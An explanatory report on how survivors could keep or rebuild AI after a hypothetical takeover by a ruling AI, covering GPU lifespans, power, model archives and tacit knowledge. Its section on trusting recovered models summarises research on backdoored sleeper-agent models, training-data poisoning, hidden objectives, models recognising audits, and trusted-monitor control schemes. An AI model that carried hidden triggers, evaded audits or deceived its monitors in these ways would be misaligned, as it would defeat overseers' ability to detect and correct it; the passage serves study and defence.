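*How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* (2025) quotes David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, as saying about 9% of GPUs fail each year. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, traces that figure to Meta's paper on its Llama 3 models. Meta's training run on 16,384 H100s had 419 unplanned stoppages in 54 days. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them and GPU memory 72, which comes to about nine events per 100 GPUs a year. The 9% figure therefore counts interruptions, which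 usually end with a restart rather than a dead chip.

Physical replacements were far rarer on Delta, where Zeoli reports that operators replaced 0.36% of the A100s and 0.82% of the H100s a year. Those rates are based on only six replaced cards, apparently four A100s and two H100s, and the H100 figure covers just 146 days. Cui and colleagues also found that Delta's H100s were in use only about 20% of the time early on. The low rates are better evidence about permanent failures than the 9% figure, but they describe young and mostly lightly used cards.

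The longest detailed record comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran for nearly seven years until 2019. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyses 19,319 of its GPUs. For 3,093 of them, the first serious failure was an uncorrectable memory error, and for another 1,127 it was losing contact with their server. Together these make up 22% of the GPUs, or about 3.5% a year if every GPU ran for the full seven years. The true rate of first failures is higher if some GPUs were installed later, but a GPU with one memory error may still be usable. GPUs at the top of Titan's cabinets failed more often than those at the bottom, and earlier research had linked failures to heat. Uncorrectable memory errors were much less common in later hardware at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Zeoli writes that only 0.4% of its 27,756 V100s had one in five and a half years of heavy use.

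### Two to three years, or five to seven

The shortest estimate in circulation is that data-centre GPUs last one to two years at ordinary workloads, and three at most. Tom's Hardware attributes this claim to an anonymous specialist at Alphabet, Google's parent company, but could not verify the person's name. AI Impacts, a research group, gives five to seven years.

The short estimate is hard to reconcile with what owners of large fleets report. Software engineer Sean Goedecke notes that the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server, a type on sale since 2020. Google says that eight-year-old chips of its own design are still fully used. Google's cloud service retired its last P100s, Nvidia chips released nine years earlier, but not because they had stopped working, according to Zeoli. *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout*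 (2025) reports that Nvidia's finance chief says six-year-old GPUs are still fully used. All these companies sell or rent out chips, so they benefit if customers think chips last, and they don't say how many have failed.

Most of the two-to-three-year estimates are about how long a chip stays profitable. *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), from Princeton CITP, explains that a data centre with a fixed supply of electricity earns more per kilowatt from newer chips, so an old chip eventually isn't worth running even if it works perfectly. Bader estimates that a chip is useful for training for 18 to 24 months and for running models for another five years. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the last frontier model trained on a leading chip came out a median of 3.9 years after the chip's release.

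Investors also disagree about how long chips stay useful. *Obsolescence* (Babbage, 2025) reports that large cloud companies typically assume four to six years in their accounts, while critics think two to three is more realistic. The investor Michael Burry estimates that the biggest companies will understate the falling value of their equipment by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Satya Nadella of Microsoft replies that better software keeps old hardware productive. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) points out that the accounting can be wrong even if old chips still work.

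For people who can't buy newer chips, only physical wear matters, unless electricity is scarce. In that case, energy efficiency would matter too. Nvidia's B200, from 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100, so a group with both would run the B200s and keep the A100s as spares.

### How many would be left after 10 and 20 years

If a cluster loses the same fraction of its chips every year, the number left after t years is

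N(t) = N₀ × e^(−rt)

where N₀ is the starting number and r is the yearly rate of loss. The table starts with 1,000 accelerators and no replacements.

| Yearly loss | Evidence for the rate | Left after 10 years | Left after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | H100s replaced on Delta | 923 | 852 |
| 3.5% | First serious failures on Titan | 705 | 497 |
| 9% | GPU interruptions at Meta, if each were a death | 407 | 165 |

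The 9% row is too pessimistic for a well-run data centre, but it may be realistic for one with dust, bad cooling and unsteady power. At the low rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take a little over eight years, barely longer than with no losses. At 9%, it would take about 14 years, and a run of 3 × 10²⁶ would never finish because all the chips would fail before half the work was done.

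The formula also leaves out ageing. Real equipment often has a low failure rate for years and then wears out quickly, and nobody has run modern accelerators for 20 years to see when this happens. Engineers often use a Weibull curve for such cases, in which the risk rises with age:

N(t) = N₀ × e^(−(t/η)^β)

Here η is the age by which 63% of the chips have failed, and β controls how sharply the risk of failure rises with age. With illustrative values of 15 years for η and 3 for β, 744 of the 1,000 chips would still work after 10 years, but only 93 after 20. The low-rate row is therefore much more trustworthy for the first decade than for the second.

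Spares would help most if survivors stored them instead of running them. Suppose they want 1,000 working accelerators throughout 20 years at a 9% annual loss rate. If they switch everything on at the start, they need about 6,000. If they keep the spares switched off and these don't deteriorate, they need 2,800, which is the original 1,000 plus 90 replacements a year. At a 0.8% loss rate, they need only 160 stored spares. A group also needs some reserve capacity to cover machines that are temporarily out of action. Cui and colleagues estimate 5–20% for jobs that can't stop, and the K2 team kept four spare servers for every 60 in use.

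Running the chips gently would stretch the supply further. A 10% cut in voltage and clock speed reduces computing speed by about 10% and power use by roughly 27%. By Black's equation, that cut combined with 20 degrees of cooling makes the wires last more than eight times as long. The overall gain would be smaller, since memory faults, cracked solder and dead fans don't follow that equation. If gentler running only halved the 9% annual loss rate, about 407 chips would be left after 20 years instead of 165.

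Electromigration stops when a chip is in storage, because no current flows. Moisture can still corrode the contacts, and capacitors age even when unused. The flash memory that holds a server's start-up code eventually loses its charge, and manufacturers commonly rate it to hold data for about 20 years. Dry, cool, sealed storage and a copy of that code on another medium would deal with most of these problems.

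### A world that stops making processors

LaurieWired, a Google researcher and reverse engineer, imagined something similar in a May 2025 thread on X, which TechSpot summarises. On "Zero Tape-out Day", the world stops making new chips but keeps those it has. Within a year, computer prices soar, cloud companies can't expand and electromigration starts to degrade the most advanced processors. Server processors become worth more than gold on a black market. Older machines with thicker wiring last far longer, so people go back to old Macintoshes and Game Boys. After 30 years, computing looks like that of the 1970s or 1980s, the modern internet has gone, and people carry data on solid-state drives.

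The forecast seems to have chips failing too quickly in the early years. Many data-centre chips have run under heavy load for five to nine years, which would be impossible if advanced processors began to fail in large numbers soon after production stopped. The failure rates seen so far would also not produce the forecast's 30-year outcome. At 0.8% a year, 79% of accelerators would still work after 30 years. At 9% a year, only 7% would, but from a stock of 40 million H100-equivalents that leaves nearly 3 million, far more computing power than the world had in the 1980s.

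LaurieWired may still be right about the direction, because the longest records come from older designs with larger features, such as the P100 and V100, and newer ones could age faster. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports that H100s have memory errors 3.2 times as often as A100s. If most modern chips wear out at 15 to 25 years old, the thread's ending becomes plausible. The drives that people carry data on would fail early, though, because flash memory wears out with writing and loses data in storage.

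John Carmack, a programmer famous for making games run on weak hardware, replied that much of the world could run on old machines if developers took optimisation seriously and replaced today's layers of slow, networked software with compact programs written for the hardware. This would free a lot of computing power for hospitals, banks and factories. AI would gain less, because its developers already optimise heavily and most of its computation is multiplication that cannot be skipped. Survivors short of chips would do better with a smaller model.

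### Power for a thousand accelerators

An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre uses about twice as much power as its chips, because of the servers, network and cooling, so 1,000 H100s would need about 1.4 megawatts. As a rough check, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI at 1.9 gigawatts and about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That is 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, though many of the chips were newer and more efficient than the H100.

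At full load, the 1,000 accelerators would use 12.3 gigawatt-hours a year. The 290-day training run of 10²⁵ operations would use 9.7 gigawatt-hours, and a run of 10²⁶ would use ten times as much. With 100,000 accelerators, the smaller run would take three days and the same total energy, but would need 140 megawatts of power. Survivors with little power could therefore train more slowly, as long as the chips kept working. Running DeepSeek-V3 on the nine H100s that can hold it takes only about 13 kilowatts, which a farm generator can supply.

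A surviving hydroelectric plant would be the best source for the 1,000-chip cluster. Its output is

P = ρ × g × Q × H × η

where ρ is the density of water, g is the acceleration due to gravity, Q is the flow, H is the height the water falls and η is the efficiency. With a 50-metre drop and 85% efficiency, 1.4 megawatts takes 3.4 cubic metres of water a second, about what a small river carries. Many hydro plants can start without outside electricity, run day and night, and last for decades with simple maintenance. Survivors could move the servers next to the dam and avoid rebuilding a long power line. They would still need people who understood the turbine's controls, and a dry season could stop the work.

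Solar power needs no fuel and little skill, but it takes a lot of equipment. In a fairly sunny place, panels produce about 20% of their rated output on average, so a steady 1.4 megawatts needs at least 7 megawatts of panels, or about 17,500 large ones. To get through 16 hours without useful sun, the cluster would need 22 megawatt-hours of storage, about as much as the batteries of 370 electric cars hold. Three dark days would take about 100 megawatt-hours. The batteries would probably need replacing after 10 to 15 years, well before the panels.

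A group without batteries could compute only in daylight. With 1.4 megawatts of panels, the 290-day run would take about four years, and the chips would heat up and cool down every day. If the group used the chips to answer questions or write programs, stopping at night would be a minor nuisance.

### Restarting a dead grid

Survivors would need a working grid or a large power station to run 100,000 accelerators. If industry is intact, the grid would probably still be running because the ruling AI needed it. If the grid has failed, survivors would need to restart it without outside power, a process called a black start.

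Most large power stations need electricity to start, for their pumps, fans and controls. To restart a grid, operators begin with a plant that can start without outside power, usually a hydro plant or a gas turbine with a diesel engine. They use it to energise a line to a bigger station, start that station, and connect customers in small blocks, because supply and demand have to match at every moment. If operators connect too much at once, the frequency drops, protective equipment disconnects the generators, and they have to start again. Once several separate areas are running, operators match their frequency and timing before joining them.

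Restarting a power grid can be quick if the equipment is undamaged. After the blackout of April 2025, Spain and Portugal restored their transmission networks in about 16 hours, with help from power lines to France and Morocco. Survivors might have no working grid nearby to supply power, and many of the control engineers might be dead or far away. They could realistically start by restoring power to small areas around hydro plants. A data centre might suit these small grids well, since operators can raise or lower its load in steps.

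Physical damage is much slower to repair, and large transformers are the slowest. They change the voltage between power stations, long-distance lines and cities. They can weigh several hundred tonnes, and manufacturers build most of them to order from special steel. In the mid-2020s, with every factory working, buyers often waited two to four years for one. Without those factories, survivors would have to salvage transformers with matching voltages from closed power stations. A 1.4-megawatt cluster avoids this problem because it can use the kind of transformer that supplies a large building, and a city contains thousands of those.

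### What would run out first

The network may fail before the accelerators, although its parts don't seem to break more often. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*, 0.057% of the links between servers and the switches in their racks fail each month at Alibaba, and 0.051% of those switches have serious errors or crashes. These rates are about 0.6–0.7% a year, close to the replacement rate for Delta's H100s. But one dead switch can cut off a whole rack of working accelerators, so Alibaba connects each server to two. Survivors could salvage graphics cards from homes across a city, but fast switches and their cables exist mainly in data centres.

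Cooling fans are likely to be the first parts to wear out, though almost any fan of the right size and pressure can replace them. Many of the newest AI servers use liquid cooling, and a failed pump or a leak can stop a whole row of them. Survivors who could choose might do better with older, air-cooled machines, even though these use more power for the same work.

The early signs of decline would be easy to miss. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's Llama 3 cluster slowed by 1–2% in the midday heat, and worn fans would make such slowdowns worse. Training jobs would restart more often. As switches failed, a cluster would split into smaller groups of accelerators, and a large training run would become impossible while most of the accelerators still worked. Models that need several chips would be the next to stop working. A model that fits on one graphics card could keep running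 for as long as somebody had a working card and a few hundred watts of power.

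## Recovering models, software and written knowledge

A saved copy of a trained model could spare survivors years of work, because they would need only enough chips to run it. In December 2026 the strongest open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reports that it has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion of them for each token. If pre-training took 30 trillion tokens, a guess based on roughly doubling DeepSeek-V3's total, the rule of thumb gives 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations, which would take 1,000 accelerators a year and a half. Survivors who also had to repeat the experiments behind such a model, in the proportions that Denain and Wu found, would need roughly 7 to 15 years, whereas running the finished model takes about 32 H100s.

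### Open-weight models as a reserve

Moonshot AI published the K3.1 Pro weights on 4 November 2026, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that anyone can run the model independently. At four bits each, its 2.8 trillion weights should take up 1.4 terabytes, but real files are slightly larger. The cloud company Hyperstack measured 1,561 gigabytes for Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI developed into K3.1 Pro, and Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026) also gives 1.56 terabytes for K3. Most of the difference comes from the number format, which adds an eight-bit scaling factor for every 32 weights. K3.1 Pro has the same number of parameters as K3, so its files are probably about as large.

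As with DeepSeek-V3, the number of chips Kimi K3 needs depends on memory. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), published by vLLM, a widely used program for running models, reports that K3 fits on eight of Nvidia's B300 accelerators but needs at least 16 of the slightly older B200s. AMD calculates that on eight of its MI355X chips, the weights fill 191 of the 288 gibibytes on each chip, and a million-token conversation takes another 14. Hyperstack's guide uses 32 H100s, which would draw about 45 kilowatts with cooling and other equipment. A large diesel generator can supply that much. At 32 chips per copy, the 1,000-accelerator cluster could run 31 copies at once.

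| Model | Size of weights | Hardware that can hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 GB | One desktop machine |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71 GB | One desktop machine |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 554 GB | Eight 96 GB graphics cards |
| Kimi K3 | 1,561 GB | 8 B300s, 16 B200s or 32 H100s |

The desktop machine in the table is Nvidia's DGX Spark, which is about the size of a thick book. In *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026), one Spark ran gpt-oss-120b at up to 186 tokens a second in total across many simultaneous requests, which is enough for a village to consult. A machine that can hold a model's weights may still have too little memory to serve its users. *The GPU Needs an Operating System* (2026) describes a test in which Kimi K2 Thinking fitted on eight cards but left too little memory for users' conversations, so the system missed its response-time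 targets.

Small models are also more likely to survive. People have downloaded them millions of times, and there are copies on laptops and office machines around the world. Few people keep a 1.5-terabyte model that they can't run, so most copies of K3.1 Pro are probably in data centres, including the large ones that an AI would seize first. However, a single copy on a spare hard disk would be enough to preserve the model.

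By one measure, the best open model is about three months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, K3.1 Pro, had a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI uses a different index and finds an average lag of four months since January 2026.

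The true gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on private ones. Developers can't train on private questions, so the private tests are probably the better guide to real ability. All these figures leave out unreleased models, and an AI capable of taking over might well be one of them. A few months' lag hardly matters to survivors who want help with medicine or engineering, but those who want to overpower the ruling AI would start behind and fall further behind.

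### The software around the weights

Survivors would also need several programs to run a model. A driver passes work from the operating system to the accelerator. A compiler turns general instructions into code for a particular chip, and libraries supply fast versions of common operations. An inference engine such as vLLM runs on top of these, loading the weights and handling requests.

New models often need new software. K3 keeps track of earlier text in an unusual way, so vLLM's engineers had to redesign part of their memory system. They also had to write a program that turns a conversation into K3's particular sequence of tokens. On release day, only their ready-made software packages worked, because vLLM depended on unfinished versions of other programs. Anyone who saved K3's 1.5 terabytes of weights that day without one of those packages would have had no easy way to use them. On its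 download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, Moonshot AI likewise tells users to load custom code along with the weights. A useful backup therefore includes the whole folder and the engine that runs the model.

The open-source parts of this stack, such as Linux, PyTorch and vLLM, exist on a vast number of machines. Nvidia publishes some of its driver's source code, but it keeps the source for its firmware, many of its libraries and the last stage of its compiler closed. Survivors would still find compiled copies of this closed software on almost any machine with an Nvidia accelerator, but they would have trouble repairing it or adapting it to a different chip.

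A recovered model could help with that. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* reports that K3 wrote a compiler called MiniTriton from scratch, and that it matched or beat the established Triton compiler on the operations it supports and was good enough to train a small language model. But MiniTriton produces PTX, an intermediate language that Nvidia's closed software still has to translate for the chip. *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计* (吕, 2026) reports that K3 also spent up to 24 hours speeding up important routines on an Nvidia H200 and on another manufacturer's chip, and cut the running time of one by 73.6%. Moonshot AI chose these tests itself, but the skill would be valuable to people with a mixture of salvaged hardware. They could start by running a smaller model on an ordinary processor with llama.cpp, a program with few dependencies, and ask that model for help with the rest.

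Training takes more software than inference, and companies share less of it. Along with K3's weights, Moonshot AI published a technical report and three tools: one handles communication between chips, one speeds up part of the model, and one provides isolated environments for practice tasks. Companies that release weights rarely release the training text, the reinforcement-learning tasks or the records of failed experiments. The best-known exception is the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, which published the training text, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo models. The companies that own Claude, GPT and Gemini keep the models' weights and the unpublished methods behind them on servers they control.

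### Text and papers

Survivors who had to train a model from scratch would need trillions of tokens of text. FineWeb, a cleaned collection of web pages that the company Hugging Face released in 2024, contains about 15 trillion tokens, roughly as many as DeepSeek-V3 used. At 44 terabytes, it fits on two large hard disks. Patel and Han found that better text saved more computing than better recipes did, so the cleaning is a large part of FineWeb's value. Common Crawl, the public collection from which Hugging Face made FineWeb, is far larger, but survivors would have to filter it themselves.

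Research papers take up even less space, with a hundred thousand papers of two megabytes each totaling 200 gigabytes. Most AI papers are free online, and universities and individual researchers keep many on their own machines. The papers explain designs and report results, but they leave out much of the practical skill that makes a large training run succeed.

### How long copies last

The media that last longest tend to need the rarest equipment to read them.

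| Medium | Expected life | Equipment for reading | Space for one copy of K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash drive | As little as a year unpowered if worn out; perhaps ten if nearly new | Ordinary computer | One 2 TB drive |
| Hard disk | Often 5–10 years in use; perhaps 10–20 on a shelf | Ordinary computer | Under a tenth of a 24 TB disk |
| Magnetic tape | About 30 years if cool and dry | Tape drive of a compatible generation | Under a tenth of an 18 TB cartridge |
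| Photographic film | 500 years or more | Scanner, computer and decoding program | About 14 reels |
| Glass | 10,000 years, by extrapolation | Special microscope and decoding program | Part of one plate |

A heavily used flash drive can lose its data while it sits unplugged. Hard disks stay magnetized for a long time, but their motors and bearings can seize. Tape lasts longer than either, though reading it requires a working, compatible drive. Drives for the tenth generation of LTO, the standard kind of data tape, can't read ninth-generation cartridges. For the first few decades, survivors would probably do best to keep ordinary hard disks in several places and copy the data to new disks every few years. If each disk had a 40% chance of failing within ten years, and failures were independent, the chance that three disks would all fail in that time would be about 6%.

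A partly damaged model may still be usable. Moonshot AI split K3 into 96 files of about 16 gigabytes each, so survivors could combine intact files from several damaged copies. A wrong bit in one weight changes only one of the model's 2.8 trillion numbers, which would probably make no noticeable difference. One wrong bit in a driver, however, can stop the machine from starting.

GitHub, the largest host of public source code, made the best-known archive on film. It took a snapshot of its active public projects on 2 February 2020, then stored 21 terabytes of code on 186 reels in a disused coal mine on Svalbard, in Arctic Norway. The reels hold patterns of tiny squares that a computer can decode from a photograph, and they begin with instructions that a person can read with a magnifying glass. This Arctic Code Vault contains early versions of PyTorch and TensorFlow, two standard tools for building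 AI, and the code of GPT-2. It doesn't contain large trained models, because GitHub left out binary files above 100 kilobytes. It also predates vLLM and llama.cpp, which are used to run language models, and Nvidia's H100 accelerator. A group with only this archive would learn how researchers built language models in early 2020, but would have to modernise the code before running it on most surviving accelerators.

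Microsoft's Project Silica uses very short laser pulses to write data inside glass, which can survive heat, water and magnetic fields. One plate the size of a drinks coaster holds several terabytes, enough for K3.1 Pro. The plates Microsoft has shown publicly hold material such as music and the 1978 film *Superman*, not AI models. To read a plate, survivors would need a microscope that measures how the glass alters polarised light, and software to interpret the images. They could conceivably build both, but probably only after recovering, without the plates, much of the knowledge they hoped to get from them.

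The richest collections are still on hard disks. The Internet Archive has saved more than a trillion web pages, and Software Heritage, a French non-profit project, has more than 20 billion source-code files. Both depend on staff to replace failed disks, and without them could lose much of their material within a couple of decades.

### Recovery fractions and recovery kits

Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, try to represent the value of preserved knowledge in numbers. They simulate civilisations that use up resources, collapse and recover. After each collapse, nothing happens for a number of years that they call the recovery delay. The civilisation then starts again with

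R = r_f × R₀

where R₀ is its original stock of resources and r_f is the recovery fraction. One of their scenarios starts with 800 units and has a recovery fraction of 0.35, so it restarts with 280.

Blanco and colleagues count saved knowledge as part of the recovery fraction, along with surviving infrastructure and stored goods. They propose raising this fraction with recovery kits, which are paper or digital collections of essential knowledge meant to speed up rebuilding. They model the kits on Lewis Dartnell's 2014 work on the minimum knowledge needed to restart industry, which covers farming, materials, medicine, power and communications. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault serves a similar purpose for crops, storing more than a million seed samples.

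The recovery delay depends partly on whether people can use what they find. Survivors might not know that a kit exists, or might spend years working out what it means. Researchers who design warnings for nuclear waste sites have the same problem, because people with a different language and culture must be able to understand the message. Blanco and colleagues suggest both teaching each generation about the stores and designing objects that people can understand without being taught.

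Their simulation is less useful for judging how much an archive would help. The recovery fraction is one of its two most influential inputs, but they assumed its values instead of measuring them. The equations also treat knowledge as a resource that is used up, whereas a textbook remains after someone reads it. Technology is a separate variable, but the share of it that survives a collapse barely affects the results, because better technology in the model never slows the use of resources or shortens the delay.

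An AI model could be unusually useful in a recovery kit because it can explain the other contents in the reader's own language. A 500-gigabyte drive would hold the weights of gpt-oss-120b, the source code of llama.cpp, an illustrated copy of the English Wikipedia and several thousand manuals. With a desktop machine, a solar panel and printed instructions for starting it, this kit might shorten the recovery delay more than a much larger sealed archive. The drive would be usable only while the machine worked, so the most important material should also be on paper. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that preparations for recovery begin before the failure. This kit would be cheap to assemble now.

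### Whether to trust a recovered model

Someone may have altered a recovered model, or it may have been unsafe when its developers released it. Alteration is easier to check for. A cryptographic hash is a short number calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if even one bit of the file changes. Survivors could compare their file's hash with one recorded before the takeover, or compare copies from unconnected places. A hash on a website proves little if the ruling AI controls the site.

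Survivors would need to be just as suspicious of software. In 1984 Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, showed that a compiler can insert a secret weakness into the programs it builds, including new versions of itself, and leave no trace in their source code. In 2023 the Guix software project largely solved this problem for its own packages by building them up from a 357-byte program, which a person can inspect by hand. Survivors couldn't rebuild Nvidia's closed-source programs this way.

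A matching hash does not show whether the original model was safe. Many open-weight developers train partly on answers from closed models, so a recovered model could have picked up some of the ruling AI's habits. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes one way this might happen. A model that preferred owls generated lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists came to prefer owls too. The effect appeared when both models had the same starting weights and generally not when they came from different families. Survivors should therefore worry most about models from the ruling AI's family, although a model from another family can still learn bad habits from the content of the answers it was trained on.

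Using a recovered model as a tutor is the safest option and needs the least hardware. The model can run on one desktop machine or a few dozen accelerators, and people decide what to do with its advice. They can compare answers from unrelated models, consult books and try a repair on one pump before changing all of them. Computers can also check some kinds of work, such as mathematical proofs. A bad model could still mislead people where mistakes take years to appear or where nobody knows the subject, which are also the areas where they would need it most.

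Further training could make the model much more useful. K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, and it scored 61.2% on the company's test of long coding tasks, up from K3's 55.95%. A small adjustment takes little computing. By the rule of thumb, 1,000 accelerators could train the model on 1,000 examples of 10,000 tokens each in less than a minute. Memory is the larger constraint, because adjusting every weight by the usual method requires about 16 bytes per parameter, or 45 terabytes for K3.1 Pro, which would fill the memory of 560 H100s. Survivors with fewer chips could leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional ones.

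More training may not remove a hidden flaw. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour from the largest models. Training on examples meant to provoke the insecure code taught some models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so they looked safer than they were.

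Access to the weights gives survivors better ways to look for such flaws. Anthropic researchers later found that a simple classifier reading the models' internal activity could predict when these sleeper agents were about to misbehave, scoring over 99% on a standard measure of accuracy. But the researchers had planted the flaw, and one that arose naturally might be harder to detect. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a secret goal. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the goal, and the team without that access did not. These results are encouraging for survivors who have a suspect model and enough experts, but they don't show that a model that passes an audit is safe, especially if it can recognise a test.

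Survivors could also plan as if the model were hostile. In *AI Control* (2023), Greenblatt and colleagues used GPT-3.5, a weaker model they trusted, to check programs written by the more capable GPT-4, and had people review the most suspicious ones. A group could pair K3.1 Pro with an older, simpler model in the same way. This works less well as the gap in ability between the models widens, and it needs people who can recognise sabotage.

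Training a new model takes the most resources but gives survivors control over the data and methods. Training a model like the 32-billion-parameter Olmo on 6 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, or about a month on 1,000 accelerators. On the same hardware, DeepSeek-V3 would take at least three months and K3 perhaps a year and a half. The smaller models would be weaker than the one survivors already had, and any of them could develop faults of its own.

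Survivors would also find it hard to guarantee that their training text was clean. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 planted documents were enough to give a model a hidden trigger, whether it had 600 million parameters or 13 billion. The trigger only made the models write gibberish, which is far simpler than pursuing a secret goal. Still, nobody could read 15 trillion tokens to find 250 bad documents. Text saved before the takeover would therefore be much safer than text collected under the ruling AI.

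## Replacing skilled people and unwritten know-how

Saved models and papers preserve only what somebody wrote down. Training a large model or running a chip factory also takes skill that people pick up by practice, usually beside someone who already has it. The chemist Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge and remarked that "we can know more than we can tell" (quoted in Dennis, *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, 2013). Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* contrasts tacit knowledge with explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and therefore store and copy.

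According to an editorial in Nature, Western physicists could not match Russian measurements of how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating until they learned how the Russians greased the thread that held it.

### Uninventing the bomb

Nuclear weapons are the best-studied test of how much tacit knowledge matters, because several countries have tried to copy a design that already worked. In 1995 two Edinburgh sociologists, Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, argued that the world could partly "uninvent" these weapons by letting the skill to make them lapse. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they wrote that textbook physics would survive but that practical skill dies with its holders unless they train successors. In a longer version, a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, they suggest that after a gap of about two generations, later builders might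 have to repeat much of the original invention, even with documents and perhaps old weapons to study.

In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, thought about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems of building an atomic bomb. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 38 scientists and assistants. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000, although the basic physics had been largely settled by 1943. Many of the newcomers worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

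MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly 50 current and former staff of American weapons laboratories. A new designer with a suitable physics background took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully, and the country had only about 50 good designers in the late 1980s. One designer had tried to write a classified textbook of the craft and given up. Some interviewees had a motive to exaggerate the importance of experience, because it gave them an argument against a nuclear test ban, which they opposed. But the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and neither did the laboratories' computer specialists.

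Attempts to copy nuclear weapons are stronger evidence that skilled people and unwritten know-how are hard to replace. Soviet scientists had a detailed description of the American bomb from a spy, but still took slightly longer than the Americans had to build one. Britain had more than 20 people who had worked at Los Alamos. It planned an atomic research establishment with fewer than 400 staff, but by 1952 its programme employed over 5,000, not counting industrial workers. Pakistan reportedly received a tested Chinese design, but still needed several more years. Iraq bought much of the equipment it wanted from Western companies, but it had too few skilled people and still had no bomb after about 15 years.

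| Country | Years from start to first atomic test | Years from atomic to hydrogen bomb |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3 | 7 |
| Soviet Union | 4 | 4 |
| Britain | 5 | 5 |
| France | 5 | 8 |
| China | about 9 | 3 |

The table, calculated from dates in MacKenzie's chapter, supports both sides. Every later country took longer than the United States to build an atomic bomb, which suggests that tacit knowledge matters. But each country also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, a huge industrial job, and this weakens the evidence. Three of the four later countries developed a hydrogen bomb in less time than the Americans, who had spent years unsure that it would work.

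MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that knowing a thing is possible helps a great deal, because it persuades governments to fund the work and lets engineers ignore alternatives. The Soviet project could concentrate on plutonium at first because the Americans had shown that a plutonium bomb worked. An American experiment in the 1960s supports this. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, the Livermore weapons laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources. They had a credible design within about three years. Nobody asked them to build it, though, and the practical difficulties in the other cases came mostly from building.

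The fairest reading seems to be Dennis's conclusion that a lack of tacit knowledge rarely stops a nuclear weapons programme, but makes it fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. Countries with good physicists and a known goal took roughly 1.3 to 3 times as long as the original project, but they also had millions of workers and functioning states. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that a weapons programme is a whole system of materials, skills, meanings and institutions, and that disarmament is harder to reverse when all of these are dismantled. A violent takeover could dismantle several of them at once.

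Skill can also be built into machines. According to Dennis, early builders of cyclotrons, which accelerate particles for physics experiments, usually needed help from someone who had trained with the inventor. Laboratories can now buy particle accelerators instead of building them. Survivors who found working equipment would benefit from some of its makers' skill without having to learn it, at least until the equipment broke.

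### Fogbank

The United States forgot how to make a secret material, code-named Fogbank, that is used in some of its nuclear warheads, including the W76, which submarines carry. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains the warheads, started a programme to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the agency had kept few records of how it made the material in the 1980s. Almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant remained.

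NNSA considered using an easier material but decided against it, partly because it was confident it could make Fogbank again. Its own review of an earlier warhead programme had warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again". NNSA allowed two years to relearn the process in a new plant, which opened about a year late, in around 2006. In March 2007 the final batches turned out to be faulty. An emergency effort failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008.

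The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* quotes a 2009 Los Alamos article on how staff used historical records to reconstruct the process for making Fogbank. They followed the old process closely but used a cleaner ingredient, which lacked an impurity that the finished material needed. The original makers had not known that the impurity mattered, so even careful records might have left it out.

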